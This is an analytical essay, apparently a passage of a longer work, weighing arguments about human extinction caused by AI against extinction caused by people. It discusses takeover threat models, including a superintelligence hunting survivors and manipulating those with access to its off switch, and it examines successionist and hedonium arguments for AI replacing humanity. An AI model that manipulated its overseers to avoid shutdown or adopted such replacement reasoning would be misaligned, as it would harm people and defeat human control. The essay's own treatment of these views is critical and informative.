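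A skyscraper destroys the ant nests beneath it, but ants survive because they live almost everywhere, including in gardens and on farms, and exterminating them would take enormous effort for no benefit. Land arthropods, the group that includes ants and other insects, contain about three times as much carbon as humanity. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that comparing people facing AI to ants facing people is misleading. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning pipes, if people could explain what they wanted. People could talk to an AI, so they might have more to offer it than ants have to offer people, at least until it had machines that did the work better.

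An AI would depend on people at first for electricity, repairs and new chips, and a weak AI couldn't kill everyone even if it tried. Those protections would end once an AI had capable robots and enough power to kill everyone. The only protection that could last is the AI caring about people, and it is disputed whether an AI would care even slightly.

Human history gives mixed support to the hope that care grows with knowledge, because greater knowledge has made people better at both protecting animals and exploiting them. Rich, well-educated societies now protect animals that their ancestors would have shot, but the same societies invented factory farming, which kills tens of billions of chickens a year.

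### Are companies already misaligned optimisers?

Some critics see a closer precedent in the economy. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described how technology companies already behave, because they pursue growth and ignore the damage. He argued that the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal makes sense, and that companies employ people who have insight but often reward them for not using it. Stross made a similar argument in a talk that December, describing corporations as very old, slow AIs that work like paperclip maximisers, with profit in place of paperclips.

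Leaded petrol harmed children's brains, although nobody wanted it to. American companies began selling it in the 1920s, even though doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and several workers died while making the additive. The additive stopped engines from knocking and made money, and its makers defended it for decades. Whole markets can also cause harm that nobody intends. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* describes habitat loss as a symptom of economies that invest heavily in machines and skills while running down nature.

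But people did stop using leaded petrol in cars. Algeria, the last country to sell it for them, stopped in 2021, about a century after its invention. Companies act at human speed, so scientists had time to measure the damage and governments had time to respond. A company also needs living workers and customers, so it can poison some of them and stay profitable, but it can't profit from killing them all. Its directors may have children who breathe the same air, and a court can dissolve the company.

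An AI with its own robots and power stations would have none of these ties, and a company that replaced all its staff with AI would lose many of them. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment is largely about what happens to economies and governments once they no longer depend on people.

Chiang uses the comparison to suggest that Silicon Valley fears AI because it projects its own habits onto it. Even if he is right about where the fear comes from, the danger could still be real. If companies pursue narrow goals and are hard to correct, that is a reason to worry about the AI they build under pressure to make money.

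### How far one species can serve as evidence

Humans wiped out tree snails without hating them, and that one example is enough to refute the claim that an agent must hate its victims to wipe them out. Zoos saved some tree snails, so it is also false that powerful agents never spare creatures they have no use for. These examples don't show how often powerful agents would do either, because humans are the only such agents anyone has observed.

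Other species provide thousands of cases of how humans treat weaker creatures, but all of them involve one kind of mind, the human one. The extinction rate also depends on which cases one counts. People have driven to extinction 0.45 per cent of the genera that conservationists have assessed. Among large land mammals, the group that adult humans belong to by weight, about half the species disappeared. These figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Humans are large and slow to breed, like many of the animals that died out, but they are also numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats.

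A wide range can help a species survive. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that 3.12 per cent of the land vertebrates that live only on islands have died out since 1500, compared with 0.30 per cent of the rest. A wide range would help less against an AI that could act everywhere at once. Most human damage came from millions of people acting without a common plan, which left gaps where other species could survive. An AI that coordinated its actions across the world could close those gaps, or it could protect people far more reliably than humans have protected wildlife.

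An AI's motives would come from training rather than evolution, which is why Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to share human kindness. Training an AI to imitate people may pass on some human attitudes, but human writing describes both cattle markets and nature reserves, and an AI could learn either way of treating the weak.

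## Does the harm people do make extinction by AI less distinctive?

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The journalist Jonathan Cook replied in an essay that superintelligence may be a "red herring". He argued that billionaires already wreck societies and the planet through war, deregulation and fossil fuels, and that the immediate danger of AI is that it gives them more power to do so. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, and Tomlinson (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, also fear the people who control AI more than AI itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries mainly about some people using AI to oppress and kill others.

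Live Science makes a related claim in its introduction to the extract from Stock's book. The magazine, not Stock, mentions "plenty of other, more likely pathways to human extinction".

Put formally, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can already cause human extinction without a superintelligent AI.
2. They are more likely to do it than an AI with goals of its own.
3. A danger deserves special concern only if it is greater than the dangers people already face.
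4. Extinction by AI therefore deserves no special concern.

Cook's essay supports a weaker claim than the first premise. He is right that people can wreck the planet, but killing everyone with present means is much harder. The second premise is about likelihood, which is only one of five ways extinction by AI might be distinctive. The others are whether the threat plans its actions, who would be responsible, what would be left afterwards, and whether the threat needs different policies. The third premise is wrong, as some arithmetic will show.

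### Is AI the likelier cause?

Most people who have estimated several extinction risks put AI first, so Live Science's claim is a minority view, though all the estimates are rough. Cook appeals to history, which has many examples of reckless rulers but none of superintelligent AI. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which didn't expect the farmer to wring its neck because he had been kind to it every morning until then.

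The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* offers a better reason for doubt, which is that earlier predictions of extinction failed. Its writer hid under a school desk in nuclear drills, then heard that nuclear winter would kill everyone, and later that climate change would. These failures are a reason to distrust people who keep predicting the end. But anyone alive to look back on predictions of extinction will find that they all failed, including any that had an even chance of coming true. The writer comes to think AI is far more likely than car emissions to end civilisation, although the writer had first asked a chatbot how AI might do it.

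### An opponent that plans

An AI trying to kill people could respond to whatever they did to survive, which a bomb or a virus can't do. In Stock's story about a superintelligence that switches itself off, 95 per cent of people die within a few months, according to *Апокаліпсис завтра*, from the Ukrainian outlet Фокус. The blackout alone would be the worst disaster in history, but with today's population it would leave about 400 million people, far more than the species needs to recover. Humanity goes extinct in the story only because the AI switches itself back on and hunts down the survivors.

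The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody similarly argues that billionaires' bunkers might work in a nuclear war but not against an AI. A bunker is much less useful against something that is looking for it, but the post goes too far in claiming that no one could possibly survive, since an AI might have reasons to spare people.

Human attackers plan too, but they need other people's help, and an AI with capable robots would not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also points out that people might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligent AI. Police can learn from a terrorist attack and prevent the next one, but nobody could correct a mistake after an AI had taken full control.

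AI is most distinctive in this sense, but only if the AI itself has the goal of killing people or getting them out of the way. If a terrorist uses an AI to design a plague, a human is still doing the planning.

### Who would be responsible?

People would be responsible for extinction by AI because they are building it, and in this sense it would be no more distinctive than nuclear war. Cook compares letting billionaires develop superintelligence to handing a toddler a bottle of bleach. But if the people in charge are that reckless, they are more likely to build an AI they can't control, so his low opinion of them is a reason to take superintelligence more seriously.

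The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame. The more people discuss what an AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. This is a fair warning about phrases such as "rogue AI", but people can blame an AI's makers and still fear the AI itself. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why ruthless private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI would cause extinction.

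Swoboda and colleagues examine a more careful version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, and since there are already good reasons to reduce those failings, there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent AI.

They reply that one can trace any disaster caused by technology to somebody's failing, if only a failure to foresee it, so the first claim may be true but uninformative. An engineer who learns that a bridge collapsed because of human error still doesn't know which bolt to replace. Similarly, someone has to study how a takeover could happen before they can learn which human failings would make it possible.

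### Would the same policies help?

Some policies would reduce both dangers. A limit on training the most powerful models, for example, would make takeovers less likely and keep those models away from terrorists. But Critch and Tsimerman think different routes to extinction call for different preventive measures. Making an AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but gives a dictator a better weapon. Nuclear disarmament would make war less deadly without changing any AI's goals.

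Basu proposes curbing the concentration of wealth in big technology companies. Cook would presumably welcome this, but it might not help prevent AI takeovers. As Basu explains, AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. Splitting one large company into five could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

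Basu also notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had any, and suggests that AI may be safer too if several countries have it. Deterrence could restrain governments, because leaders don't want their own people to die. It wouldn't restrain misaligned AIs in the same way, since they could deter each other without protecting any people.

People can still decide not to build superintelligent AI, but it is too late to make that choice about nuclear weapons. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "don't build one", and agree that it is possible to intervene at this stage. They have much less faith in later interventions, such as switching the machine off, because a superintelligent AI would be good at manipulating the people with access to the switch. Pinker's advice is sound,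 but a company may ignore it if it expects a rival to go ahead.

### Adding the risks together

Suppose that people have a 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century with weapons or environmental damage, and that misaligned AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing it. (These numbers are invented.) If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9 per cent.

The combined risk is slightly less than 7 per cent because humanity can die out only once. The risk from AI would still matter if the human-made risk were larger. If people had a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, the total would be 24 per cent, and removing the risk from AI would lower it to 20 per cent. Removing it would make no difference only if people were certain to kill everyone anyway.

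The two risks affect each other, and AI could make the human-made one worse. Johnstone relays a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air when human analysts caught the error. A clash over one ship would not itself cause extinction, but mistakes like this can start wars between nuclear powers. AI can also help people who mean harm. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that AI in the wrong hands could lead to a billion deaths, according to Workers World's *We don't fear AI* (2026).

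AI could also reduce the human-made risk. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that people could engineer a deadly virus without AI, and that AI might help develop a vaccine against all such viruses.

| Case | Risk from people | Risk from misaligned AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| AI doesn't affect the human-made risk | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
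| AI doubles the human-made risk | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| AI removes three quarters of the human-made risk | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

Even in the last case, people are in more danger than they would be without advanced AI. They would be safer with it only if the risk from misaligned AI were below about 1.5 per cent. But this result depends on how likely people are to cause extinction without AI. If that chance were 20 per cent and AI reduced it to 5, the total risk of extinction would fall from 20 per cent to about 10, even with the 5 per cent risk from misaligned AI.

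Someone who thinks people are very likely to destroy themselves therefore has a real argument for building advanced AI, though Cook doesn't intend that conclusion. The argument is weaker if a less powerful AI could do the same job. For example, a program could design vaccines without being capable of taking over the world.

### "People are worse"

Dismissing one problem because another is worse is known as the fallacy of relative privation. For example, smoking kills far more people than house fires do, but people still need smoke alarms.

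A good point about priorities lies behind the fallacy. Governments have limited money and attention, so they can't give every danger all the effort it deserves. They should direct extra effort to where it would achieve the most, which isn't always the biggest risk. If a billion dollars could cut the risk from AI from 5 per cent to 4.9, or the risk from weapons from 2 per cent to 1.5, the money would do five times as much good if it were spent on reducing the risk from weapons.

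*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It argued carefully that more urgent harms, such as inequality and abuses of power, deserved more weight because most of the signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now that Hinton and Hubinger take extinction within ten years seriously. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also declines to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

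In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) repeats the complaint that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from present harms, in this case data centres and AI weapons. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that attention works this way. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. He is only one politician, but this is the opposite of what Lennard's argument implies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent extinction.

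### Would nature recover?

After a nuclear war or a pandemic, forests would eventually grow over the empty cities. Some people who worry about misaligned AI argue that this would not happen after an AI takeover. A war ends, but the AI would still be there, competing with plants and animals for sunlight, water and land. If it wanted raw materials, it would also have a use for what lies underneath them. Under each square metre of the Earth's surface there are

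6 × 10²⁴ / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ kilograms

of rock and metal, or about 12 million tonnes, and living things use hardly any of it.

The argument assumes that the AI always wants more resources, keeps its industry on the Earth, and doesn't value living things. Any of these could be false. An AI that killed people because they might build a rival would not have that reason to kill whales. In Stock's scenario, wild animals outlast civilisation and prey on the human survivors. An AI might also learn to value nature more easily than human welfare, because leaving a forest alone is a fairly simple instruction. But an AI willing to leave the Earth alone for the sake of the forests might well spare people too.

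The argument is strongest if people die because of industrial expansion. The same heat and loss of land would kill most other large animals, and they couldn't recover while the industry kept running. If people used AI to make a pathogen that affected only humans, wildlife would probably do very well.

### Heirs and replacements

An AI takeover might also leave behind a successor, and some people think this would make human extinction less of a loss. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's description of "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if people died out. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should not resist succession. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises the view of another advocate,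 Dan Faggella, who thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans but still accept that digital species might replace humanity.

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, although Musk didn't quite say so.

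The philosophical case is simplest for someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, whoever feels it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that a superintelligent AI that accepted this view would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the material that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Hedonium is much like computronium, except that its purpose is pleasure. Human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure, so the AI would replace them along with everything else.

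Bostrom suggested a compromise that would keep the Milky Way for people and leave a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. By his figures, this would give up only about a hundred-billionth of the possible pleasure. An AI with even a slight doubt about its moral theory could accept that loss.

A successor can reduce the loss only if its existence has value, which many people think requires consciousness. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes the argument that a world without consciousness has no value. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so people could hand over the world to something that felt nothing.

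An indifferent AI successor could make the loss larger. The Earth has roughly a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable, about 15 times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out. If a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species might evolve before then, but an AI that kept the planet for its machines would prevent this. If the AI spread to other galaxies, it could also take resources from any aliens who might have used them better. It is hard to say how much this adds to the loss, because a species like ours has evolved only once in about four billion years of life on Earth.

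Torres criticises both AI successionists and many of the people who reject their view. Torres argues that these opponents also want posthumans to replace our species, but want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres calls both views "pro-extinctionist". Altman wrote in 2017 that merging with AI was probably humanity's best hope. Torres replies that people who uploaded their minds would become a different species, so merging in this way would itself be an extinction. In The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres adds that billionaires would never let most people join them.

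Torres is right to ask who would be left out, and the phrase "humanity survives" can hide an enormous change. But people can want to upload themselves without wanting everyone else to die. The merger Altman described could be as mild as a close friendship with a chatbot. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to help people, not entities to replace them.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of people remained. The answer depends on whether a person survives being copied. Consent matters too, as it does in Greenblatt's count of deaths.

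Others expect people to stay alive but lose control. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he sees no future except permanent rule by AI once superintelligence arrives. He preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying.

### Is humanity worth saving?

Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* recalls the slave trade and the famines in which merchants shipped grain away from starving people, and suggests that, given this record, losing control to a smarter AI starts to "sound like a promotion". A harsher view is that a species that runs factory farms would be no great loss. Critch and Tsimerman give some of their imagined terrorists similar motives, such as punishing humanity for genocide or giving AI a "fresh start" without human flaws.

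One reply is that extinction would kill the victims of human harm as well as the small number of powerful people whom Cook and Common Dreams blame for it. The dead would include about two billion children.

The AI might also behave no better than people do. Common Dreams hopes for an intelligence wise enough to choose differently from today's rulers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) allows that cleverer AIs might be more moral, but argues that people still wouldn't be safe. People disagree about which moral code is right, and some of the leading candidates might not favour keeping humans, as the hedonium example shows. An AI that covered the Earth with machines would end factory farming, but the animals would die too.

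People can also improve, as they did when they abolished legal slavery. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who says that people want future generations to flourish and not just survive. On this view, the harm people have done is a reason to change how they live, which they can do only if they survive.

Even someone who rejects all these replies has no reason to single out AI. If human survival is worth little, preventing a nuclear war or a plague that would kill everyone is also worth little.
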